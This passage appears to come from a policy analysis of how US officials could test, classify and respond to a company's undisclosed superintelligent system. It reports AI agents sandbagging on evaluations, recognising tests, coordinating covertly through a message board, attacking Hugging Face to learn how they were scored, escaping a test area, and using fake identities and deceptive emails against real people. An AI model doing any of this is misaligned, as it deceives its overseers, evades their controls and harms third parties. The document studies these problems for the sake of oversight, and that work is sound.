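Suppose officials start with a 5% probability that a claim of superintelligence is true, and they have a test that 90% of superintelligent systems and 20% of lesser systems would pass. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Of 1,000 such claims, 50 would be true and 950 false. The systems behind 45 of the true claims and 190 of the false ones would pass the test, so 45 of the 235 passes, or about 19%, would come from true claims. In the directive's language, a claim is still "very unlikely" to be true after its system passes, even though most systems behind false claims fail.

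If the 235 then take a second test with the same pass rates, and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 40.5 of the true cases and 38 of the false ones pass again. The probability rises to about 52%, a "roughly even chance". Each pass multiplies the odds by 90/20, or 4.5. The odds start at 1 to 19, and two passes raise them to slightly better than even. A third would bring the probability to about 83%.

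This works only if the tests are independent, meaning that a lesser system that passed the first test is no more likely than other lesser systems to pass the second. Real tests rarely meet that condition. Developers train models on problems that resemble well-known tests, and two agencies may borrow questions from the same specialists. A model can also be very good at short problems with clear answers but poor at long, messy projects, and it will then pass any number of tests made of short problems. OpenAI's October success rates varied widely, which shows how much the results depend on what examiners choose to test.

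Suppose 80% of the lesser systems that passed the first test would also pass the second. After the second pass, 152 false cases would remain alongside the 40.5 true ones, and the probability would rise only from 19% to 21%. Officials who treated the two results as independent evidence would overestimate how much the second one added.

The July attack on Hugging Face showed that test runs can fail to be independent because agents communicate with one another. Nolan reports that OpenAI's security researchers traced the attack to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August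 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the board, so their runs could not be counted as separate measurements.

### Models that know they are being tested

A system may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Recognising a test is harmless in itself, but it allows a model to adjust its behaviour to suit the examiners.

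Some models have similarly underperformed when researchers gave them a motive. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave models an arithmetic test and a document saying the developer would remove their arithmetic skills if they scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the answers right when it had a reason to do well, and about a third when the document gave it a reason to do badly. The researchers created this conflict deliberately, so the result does not show how often models underperform in ordinary tests. Both experiments used models that are now far behind the frontier.

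More recently, METR concluded after an investigation that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to have done so mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored. A superintelligent system with the same aim would be much better at finding this out.

Deliberate failure would matter more to officials than cheating, because they would be tempted to treat a failed test as good news. In the worked example, a single failure lowers the probability that the system is superintelligent from 5% to about 0.7%, low enough that most people would stop worrying. But if enough superintelligent systems failed on purpose that only half passed, a failure would lower the probability only to about 3%.

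Testers can try to get around this by looking for signs of concealment inside the model, or by examining records of its ordinary work for the company, which it had less reason to treat as a test. In the test case, those records cover several weeks and may well be better evidence than anything a new examiner could produce in 30 days. But the company controls the records, and officials would have to know which ones to request.

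Testing can also be dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests in July 2026. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain real software. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, and its researchers still do not fully understand why the models turned to real targets. An agency testing a superintelligent system would want to cut it off from the internet completely, but a system given hacking puzzles on an isolated computer might realise it was being tested.

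### Work that nobody can mark

Examiners can judge some superhuman work without being able to do it. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, and examiners can see whether an attempt to break into a server succeeded. Tests like these could establish fairly quickly that the system is better than people at mathematics and hacking.

Testing would not establish that the system is better than people at nearly everything. Suppose it writes a plan for defending Taiwan that the best military planners think is foolish. They may be right, or they may have missed something, and the plan can't be fully tested without a war. The same problem applies to safety. If the system proposes a method for controlling its successors and the company's researchers can't follow the reasoning, their approval is weak evidence that the method works.

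Officials could break large pieces of work into steps that people can check, or have other AI systems look for errors. Both approaches help, but a plan can fail even when each step is sound, and models trained in similar ways may miss the same errors. The government can also draw on a large stock of secrets that the companies lack. An unpublished result from a nuclear weapons laboratory, or a software flaw that only the NSA knows about, makes a good test question because officials know the answer and the system cannot have read it. However, such questions only test the system on problems that people have already solved.

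### Who would do the examining?

Zelikow and colleagues argued in December 2024 that governments need their own testers. They wrote that companies "should not grade their own homework" and lack both the secret intelligence and the commercial motive to explore what a hostile state might do with their technology. They want evaluators who can push models to reveal dangerous abilities, and even build dangerous models in secure conditions to learn how others might. They also want governments to keep enough access to the most advanced models to decide "when and whether to take extraordinary measures to secure them". A government that began assembling such a team only after hearing about the system would be too late.

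The same essay says governments will not match the companies' money, staff or knowledge for the foreseeable future. It proposes a partnership in which companies do most of the technical work and officials know enough to judge its quality. This seems realistic, but it makes the assessment weakest where the company has most to hide. Officials have since gained some experience. According to Defense One, The New York Times has reported that the NSA uses versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks. Finding flaws in a model takes different skills from using one to find flaws in a network, although the same people could learn both.

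The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) addresses errors by the government. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already do secret work for the government and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Officials would still make the final decision, and a civilian standards agency would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

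The calculation above shows why a second set of examiners would be valuable in the test case, particularly if it designed its own tests instead of repeating the NSA's. But the centres depend on defence agencies for their work, so they would be more independent of the company than of the government. Using them would also take up part of a 30-day review. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a smaller reform, in which a public screen based on computing power or capability would let developers know whether the government is reviewing their models, while the detailed tests stay secret.

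The Pentagon is supposed to plan further ahead. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 provides for an AI Futures Steering Committee, chaired jointly by the department's second-ranking civilian and the country's second-ranking military officer. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the committee to write a policy for evaluating and governing systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including AGI. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified part that the Pentagon must publish, and it expires at the end of that year.

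Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign that it existed by 30 June, three months after the deadline for setting it up. However, the law does not require the Pentagon to announce it. They warn that the committee's busy members may leave the work to subordinates, who could write an adequate report but put off the hard questions. A few members of Congress have taken an interest. Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Pentagon about the committee in March, mainly because of competition from China, and an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June proposed a separate "AGI Preparedness Initiative".

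A different Pentagon team must write a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and apply it to the department's major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that a system counts as "major" if it has at least 500 users in the department each year. The system in the test case has no users there, so the requirement would not cover it. The steering committee has a wider remit but no power to examine a model that an American company keeps to itself.

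## What kind of threat would it be taken for?

Officials who accepted that the system existed and was dangerous could still disagree about what the danger was. They might see property that a foreign state could steal, a weapon that others could misuse, a system that might escape control, a company strong enough to rival the state, or a supplier on which the military depends. Each view would put a different agency in charge and suggest different first steps, some of which would conflict.

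### Property that a foreign state could steal

The FBI would lead, and the NSA's AI Security Center would advise the company. Both are familiar with this kind of problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the 2024 arrest of a Chinese national in California for stealing AI trade secrets from Google. Those secrets concerned chips and software for data centres. Losing model weights would be worse, because they are the finished product, and a thief would need only enough suitable chips to run the model. By comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to test a copy of the plutonium bomb after its spies obtained the design in 1945.

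Copying is also quick. Suppose the weights are two trillion numbers stored at one byte each. They would fit on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could copy them in about four and a half hours. One defence is to cap how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. At one megabit per second, the same theft would take about six months, while staff could still receive roughly 40 pages of text every second. A tight cap is more practical in the test case than for most models because the system has no outside customers. It would not stop an engineer with permission to move the weights, or the system itself if it found a flaw in the cap.

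Officials who feared theft would vet staff, guard buildings and limit the number of people who know about the system. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that these steps could also keep the weights from terrorists and criminals. But officials would be treating the company as a victim, and a well-guarded system may still be deceiving its operators. Secrecy would also leave fewer people who might notice the deception.

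### A weapon that others could misuse

The Department of Homeland Security would probably lead, since it includes the agency that warns power and water companies about cyberattacks. The department would want the company to hold the system back while defenders fixed the flaws it could exploit. Executive Order 14409 mostly follows this approach, with its hacking benchmark and early access for trusted partners.

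Holding back one model may not achieve much. Gupta and Reddie argue in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that attackers can get dangerous capabilities from specialised systems that use specialised data and widely available hardware, so controls on the largest language models block only one route. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on defence planning, reports no satisfactory answer to "extreme democratization", the spread of dangerous abilities to very large numbers of people.

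In the test case, only the company's staff can use the system. An official worried about misuse by outsiders might conclude that the danger starts at release, and that the company is behaving responsibly by keeping the system internal.

### A system that might escape control

No agency would clearly lead. CAISI has the closest expertise but works only by agreement with companies. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the case went to the FBI. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reports that an agent had been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realised, and that the FBI had received a report by then. Criminal investigators normally look for a person who intended the harm, but in a case like this there may not be one.

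The natural response is to cut the system's network access, stop it from designing successors and perhaps switch it off. Members of both parties in Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July. But focusing on control can lead a government to overlook what the people in charge want. A perfectly obedient system would pass every check on whether it can be controlled, even if its owners planned to use it against competitors or the government.

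### A company that could rival the state

The White House would have to lead, because no agency has the job of comparing a company's power with the government's. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce competition law, but a company could use its new system to break into banks and ministries even if the system had no customers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has imagined AGI that could overthrow the US government. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) quotes this scenario as an example of apocalyptic rhetoric.

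Officials who took the possibility seriously might put inspectors inside the company, require several people to approve major uses of the system, or take it over. They would be less likely to notice the danger of a takeover, which would give the president, or whoever ran the system for the president, the same power that had alarmed them in a chief executive's hands.

### A supplier on which the military depends

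The Pentagon would lead. In May 2026 it announced agreements to put eight leading AI companies' products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, so the company in the test case may already be a military supplier even though no soldier has used its new system. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States as a customer that cannot replicate the technology or easily walk away from it. Other governments are more exposed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls dependence on foreign-controlled models a serious risk for states without a frontier developer, but mostly a future one, because basic security failings still explain most successful intrusions.

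A buyer worried about losing access uses several vendors, writes strict contracts and asks for its own copy of the weights. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government holding the weights need not worry about a vendor's policies or finances. But a buyer with this worry also tends to want more of the product sooner, before anyone has settled whether it is safe.

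These priorities would conflict within days. Officials worried about theft would want fewer people to have access, but guarding against loss of control would require outside examiners. Giving power companies early access would create more places to steal the system from. The Pentagon would want a copy on its own network, while other officials would want no more copies made. Preventing theft would probably take priority at first, because the FBI has clear authority, the company would welcome the help, and nobody would have to accuse the company of anything.

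### What NSPM-11 treats as the danger

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, three days after Executive Order 14409. It governs how national security agencies use AI, so it shows only some of the dangers the government fears.

The memorandum's main aim is fast adoption. Agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay" and buy from several vendors. The memorandum calls only foreign AI a threat, and the Director of National Intelligence must prioritise collecting intelligence on it. By early October, defence and intelligence agencies were to partner with "willing" American developers to protect their technology, including from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers. The help may include threat intelligence, staff vetting, joint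 attack exercises and better security for data centres. In the test case, outsiders cannot see the system's answers, so a foreign rival could not easily distil it, but the company could use most of the other help.

The memorandum's firmest language concerns suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though waivers of up to a year are possible. Nguyen and Horowitz both connect these provisions to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

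The memorandum's published text does not use the phrase "loss of control". Its nearest concept is "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Agencies must prioritise research on controllability and ensure that the AI they adopt is controllable, but the latter requirement does not cover a system that a company keeps for itself. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which covers degraded performance and lost data. A system that performed very well while working against its operators would fit that definition poorly. The published text uses the term only in the definition, though a classified annex, due by early September, may use it and may discuss loss of control more fully.

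The supplier provisions could even make loss of control harder to handle. Suppose the Pentagon had a copy of the system on a classified network, and the company then discovered that the system was deceiving its operators. On a plain reading of the provisions, the company should have no way to switch that copy off. Officials could do it themselves, but they would first have to believe the company's warning and give up a tool they had come to rely on.

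NSPM-11 replaced a Biden memorandum, NSM-25. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC objects that NSM-25 came with a framework that banned some uses and set minimum safeguards, while NSPM-11 has no equivalent. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change. He worries less about the wording than about whether this White House will follow it.

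### RAND's five hard problems

Mitre (2025) asked senators in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* what the government would do if a leading lab announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of humans. The testimony drew on a February 2025 RAND paper that Mitre wrote with Joel Predd.

| RAND's problem | What could happen | Closest of the five framings |
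|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A state suddenly gains a decisive advantage, such as a cyber strike that leaves the enemy unable to strike back | Property to steal |
| Systemic shifts | AGI changes what makes countries powerful, and those that adopt it best gain most | Military supplier |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI acts as a "malicious mentor" and guides amateurs towards dangerous weapons | Weapon to misuse |
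| Artificial entities | AGI acts independently and, in the extreme case, resists being turned off | Escape from control |
| Instability | Countries and companies race, misjudge one another and stumble into conflict | None |

RAND's list mainly covers how AGI could change the balance of power between states, so it includes dangers that could arise without theft, crime or a malfunction. For example, a cautious company whose system works as intended could still set off an arms race. According to Mitre, rivals' beliefs about a country's AGI could matter as much as the system's actual capabilities.

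The list does not include a company that rivals its own government. In the hypothetical, the lab announces its model, and the testimony does not discuss a lab that stays silent or refuses to cooperate. Officials who used the list as a checklist could therefore be well prepared for China but have no plan for dealing with the company's board.

Mitre later warned that progress on one problem could make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). In the test case, officials who treated the system as a wonder weapon might keep it highly secret. Foreign governments that heard rumours would then have little other information and might assume the worst, which could tempt one of them to sabotage the system.

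### When "security" licenses exceptional measures

Securitization is political scientists' term for turning an issue into a security matter. In the original theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in the 1990s, someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable, such as the nation, and calls for urgent measures outside normal politics. The attempt succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim, which it may do even if the danger is not real.

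Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American texts and statements about AI, separating language about threats, such as enemies and emergencies, from language about risks, such as precautions and regulation. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times in a 2019 report. About 11% of the passages they coded in that report concerned militarization and 3% concerned regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were about 2% and 20%. They conclude that an agency's mandate shapes how it describes the danger, which would make the choice of lead agency very important in the test case. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the two documents had different purposes and came from different administrations, and the researchers also raise politics as another possible explanation.

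American policy in 2026 only partly fits the theory. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). This language presents AI as a matter of national survival, but mainly to argue for developing it faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that equating AI leadership with national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". The exceptional measure may therefore be exempting companies from rules rather than restraining them.

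Campaigners in Britain, by contrast, want superintelligence formally recognised as a threat to national and global security, and Ahmed reports that more than 125 lawmakers support this. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, favours a ban and argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control (Browne (2026)). On this view, humanity needs protecting from the technology more than from a rival country. By late July the campaign had not won formal recognition of the threat.

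In the test case, officials might easily persuade others that there was an emergency. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) suggests that people resist abstract claims of threat less when they have no direct experience to compare them with, and only the company's staff would have used this system. But if the response were secret, officials might have to persuade only the president, a few members of Congress and perhaps a judge. The government could then take exceptional measures without giving the public a chance to accept or reject them.

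In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht warned in March 2025 that confident predictions of a security takeover could help bring one about. Large developers might gain protection from new competitors, defence firms contracts, and safety advocates a hearing from Republicans. Leicht expected secrecy to weaken outside experts and democratic oversight, and thought the change would be hard to reverse. Leicht saw little sign at the time that security agencies were taking charge. That view looks dated given the NSA's new role in reviewing models, but the warning about secrecy has held up well.

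### The case that this is a mistake

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan regard AI as a "normal technology" that may be as important as electricity, but that societies absorb gradually and can manage through ordinary policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. If the president used emergency powers to seize the company's servers before anyone had been hurt, the seizure would be extraordinary in all three ways.

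Their practical objection is that keeping dangerous AI in a few hands relies on a single barrier. They expect competitors to match the best models within months, and one cheaper training method could make the barrier useless. They would rather focus on resilience, for instance by helping hospitals fix software flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help no matter whose AI an attacker uses. They add that automated tools have outperformed unaided humans at finding some software flaws for years, and that free access to those tools helped defenders. They see the government's earlier attempt to restrict encryption as a warning. The government used export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer, but eventually retreated, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

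Some sceptics go further and doubt that a system like the one in the test case will ever exist. Lindsay, a security scholar, put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, and blamed much of the alarm on companies and officials who profit from it. In September, Newport (2026) wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that AI labs have no idea how to build superintelligence and are many key innovations away from it.

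The events of 2026 have made that confidence hard to defend. Within three months of Newport's essay, Alpöge had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported, and OpenAI's internal model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar. OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of their longer research tasks in October, so none of this amounts to superintelligence, but anyone who puts the probability near zero now needs a much stronger argument. Williams (2026), in the November essay *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, says it would be wrong to dismiss predictions of imminent superintelligence as the work of charlatans. Lindsay's point about motives still holds, since people can profit from exaggerating a real danger.

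Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is harder to answer because it does not depend on AI staying weak. But in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July lecture, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, such as AI systems that build better AI systems. The company in the test case already uses its system to design the next ones, so this case may be the exception Narayanan allows for. A delay of a few months would also be worth more if each month brought a much stronger model. Resilience protects hospitals from hackers better than it protects a government from a company with a superintelligent system.

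Governments could adopt some useful measures without presenting AI as an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that Biden's reporting rule resembled what governments ordinarily demand of drug and aircraft makers, but they think a system for registering, monitoring and controlling every AI above some level of capability would probably require securitization first. Congress could pass an ordinary law requiring companies to report their strongest internal models and admit examiners, provided it acted before the system existed. Otherwise, officials would be more likely to use emergency powers.

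## What do exercises and scenarios suggest officials would do?

No government has yet had to respond to a superintelligent system, so the closest evidence about how officials would behave comes from written scenarios and from tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented crisis. Both suggest that officials would spend much of the first meeting arguing about what had happened, and that fear of China would push many of them towards helping an American developer.

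### How RAND runs its exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises mostly imitate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, where the most senior security officials agree on advice for the president. Each two-hour exercise has 10 to 16 players representing government departments and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor. The players read intelligence reports and news about a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, question an expert, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action. In a second turn, the crisis gets worse or changes direction, and the players repeat the process.

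In October 2025, RAND researcher Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page, the number of runs is now in the hundreds. The four reports discussed below cover 46 runs, so they leave out most of the series. They also leave out Cyber Surprise, which Girven listed among the scenarios still to be written up.

In RAND's exercises, a notetaker records each discussion. Analysts who watched it use the notes to identify the questions on which the players' advice depended, and the abilities and plans the players wished they had. RAND reports these findings as themes, so a reader can learn that an idea came up in all four runs of a scenario but not how many players supported it.

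### A company that says it has built AGI

Two Moonshots is the closest of these scenarios to the test case because it centres on a private American developer. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion trying to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

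*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the scenario. Players wanted to know whether either of the scenario's claims was true but had no quick way to find out. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they looked for sensitive or even classified data that the government could give AI companies.

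Players disagreed about how much it would matter if China reached AGI first. Those who expected the winner to gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if it bypassed normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. Part of the disagreement came from how players defined AGI, since different definitions led them to different views of how much time they had.

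The order of the news probably affected the advice. Players had spent the first turn on a huge Chinese programme before the company appeared, and after that, a company asking for help looks like an ally. In the test case, the company has not asked for anything, and officials might discover that it had kept quiet for weeks. If the first turn had been about a model deceiving its developer, the same players might have discussed inspectors before electricity.

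### An attack with no known author

The game Robot Insurgency starts with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure such as water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks occur around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the government learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. Nobody controls the agents, their motives are unknown, and they have spread through digital systems worldwide and started taking over factories.

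*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which the players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and advised a show of strength to stop China from moving in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they advised building a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they thought China's help would be needed almost immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread further. A government that had already begun mobilising against China would find it very hard to ask for that help.

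Players found some steps that made sense no matter who was responsible. They would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown, and they didn't know which machines were most at risk or what to unplug first. With nothing better available, they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

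They also lacked people who could quickly analyse an AI model and work out what it was doing. Many players pointed out that most such people work for AI companies. Information about the agents' behaviour would have to come from whoever owned or ran the infected networks. In one run, players realised that the agents had probably compromised the communications needed to coordinate a response.

All four groups wanted to attack the agents in the second turn, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four also wanted to work with China, ideally through a private channel set up in advance. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck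 equipment needed to end the crisis.

The scenario does not say who built the agents, so players had no company to question or search, and they discussed AI developers mainly as a source of expertise. Real officials may know which company is responsible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to a known American company, and officials could at least ask it what the agents were doing.

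The four runs mostly show what policy researchers think a cabinet officer should say, because only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials. Eleven of those officials took part in the same run, and 33 of the 39 players in the other three runs were analysts from RAND or other research organisations. Some of the officials were very senior, including former deputy secretaries.

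### A pandemic and an economic crisis

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, and governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players argued about whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict the models or pursue the people likely to misuse them. They also worried that tighter security would hold back science and business.

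Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This would help against any pandemic, and officials could fund it without first settling whether AI was to blame. But it would do little about an AI system that had not yet harmed anyone.

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), RAND's newest report, covers 26 runs of two scenarios, Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society, held between April 2025 and May 2026. The players came from government, business and civil society, and in nearly every game they warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm the safety net. RAND concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government currently has.

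In the test case, almost nobody outside the company has lost work to the system yet. But the warning is a reason for the economic departments to attend the first meeting, because a security official might approve the system's release once its hacking abilities were under control, and the Treasury would then have to deal with the economic consequences.

### The Canadian workshop

On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed five possible situations in 2030:

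- AI has barely advanced since 2025.
- AI is more advanced but still short of AGI, and society depends on it heavily.
- Two or more actors control superintelligent systems.
- A single actor controls one.
- Nobody can control the superintelligent systems that exist.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude in *AI National Security Scenarios* that governments must prepare for all of these scenarios, including one in which a private company develops superintelligence within five years. Some of the participants' recommendations went much further than anything in the Two Moonshots takeaways. One was to prevent any actor from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable. Another was to build checks inside companies so that a chief executive and a few allies could not take control of such a system.

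The difference probably has several causes. Canada has no leading developer to protect, so it has less to lose from slowing the race. The Ottawa group also had a whole day to plan for 2030, while RAND's players had two hours to respond to a crisis. The Ottawa organisers chose scenarios that highlight neglected risks, including two in which a superintelligent system leads to tyranny or threatens human survival, so participants would naturally recommend preparing for them.

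That makes the main finding weak evidence about how likely these futures are, but others have begun to use it in policy arguments. *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, a later Canadian commentary, cites the exercise as concluding that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems. The participants may well be right, but the workshop assumed from the start that such systems were possible.

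### The government in *AI 2027*

Exercises cover the first few hours of a government's response, while written scenarios can follow it for months. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which already has a contract with the Pentagon.

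AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that shows officials a model that hacks nearly as well as the best humans. Someone suggests nationalising the company, but the president listens to advisers from the technology industry and only adds security requirements to its contract. After China steals the model's weights, the White House sends military and intelligence staff to help guard the company and approves cyberattacks on its Chinese rival. Later, a whistleblower leaks evidence that a newer model is working against its developers, and officials join OpenBrain's leaders on a committee to oversee the company.

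The committee must decide whether to keep using the model, and the story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using it, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to move rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. Humans survive, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

The government in *AI 2027* usually acts after a shock and tries the mildest measure first. This seems believable, and it resembles the reasoning behind RAND's exercises, whose designers expect AI policy to develop mainly through crises. But *AI 2027* also drew on wargames, so the resemblance is not independent confirmation. OpenBrain briefs officials early, which makes their position easier than in the test case, but they still learn about the most serious problem at the same time as the press.

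The writers have since tried to correct a common misreading. They intended the scenario to be close to the single most likely course of events, while their median dates for AGI, by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035. They explained this first in a footnote and later in the foreword. Their 2026 scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments do not intervene. By November the AI Futures Project, which published both scenarios, had moved its forecasts much closer again.

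These corrections concern dates and are of little help in forecasting the government's behaviour, which is much harder. Even a scenario made up entirely of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. Suppose a scenario depends on six government decisions, and each has a 60% chance of going as described if the earlier ones did. The chance that all six do is 0.6⁶, or about 5%.

*AI 2040* is even less useful for predicting what officials would do, because Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it as a recommendation. In it, Washington and Beijing act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. They consider this plausible enough to aim for, but *AI 2040* also restates their *AI 2027* prediction of extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

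### Plans made in advance

Players in all these exercises wished for plans that did not exist. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues had already examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system that could escape control, the theft of a model's weights, and users getting around a model's safeguards to make biological weapons. The first two could easily happen in the test case. But the paper was written when Biden's reporting rule still gave the government a source of early warning, which it has since lost.

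The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025, which followed two tabletop exercises, is more practical. It explains how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems. Because it treats AI mainly as a target, it would help an official if thieves broke into the company in the test case, but much less if the AI system itself broke into a network.

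RAND has done more work on loss of control than the government has published. A 2025 report by Somani and colleagues for RAND's European branch divides the response into detecting an incident, alerting the right people and containing the system. Michael Vermeer, who helped write the Robot Insurgency report, separately examined three ways to fight a rogue AI that had already spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a shutdown of the global internet, and other AI systems built to hunt it down. He found that they might not work and that the first two would do terrible damage either way. The Robot Insurgency players had turned to some of the same ideas, so a better plan would probably have to take effect before the system escaped.

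In the test case the system is still in the company's data centres, so containing it would mean restricting its network access with the help of the people who run it. This is far easier than hunting for copies across the internet, but officials would need a named contact at the company and an agreement about who could order the restriction. After the Hugging Face attack, Mehta (2026) concluded in *Out of Bounds* that both the developers' security practices and the structures for overseeing them were deeply flawed.

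Other recent proposals from RAND are broader strategies. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, want the government to recruit more AI experts, get better access to AI and keep running wargames. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would prioritize avoiding a strategic disaster over winning or slowing the race to AGI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks damaging AI incidents may become a permanent feature of life and argues for building resilience to them. All three strategies would leave the government better prepared, but they don't specify whom an official should contact on first learning of the system.

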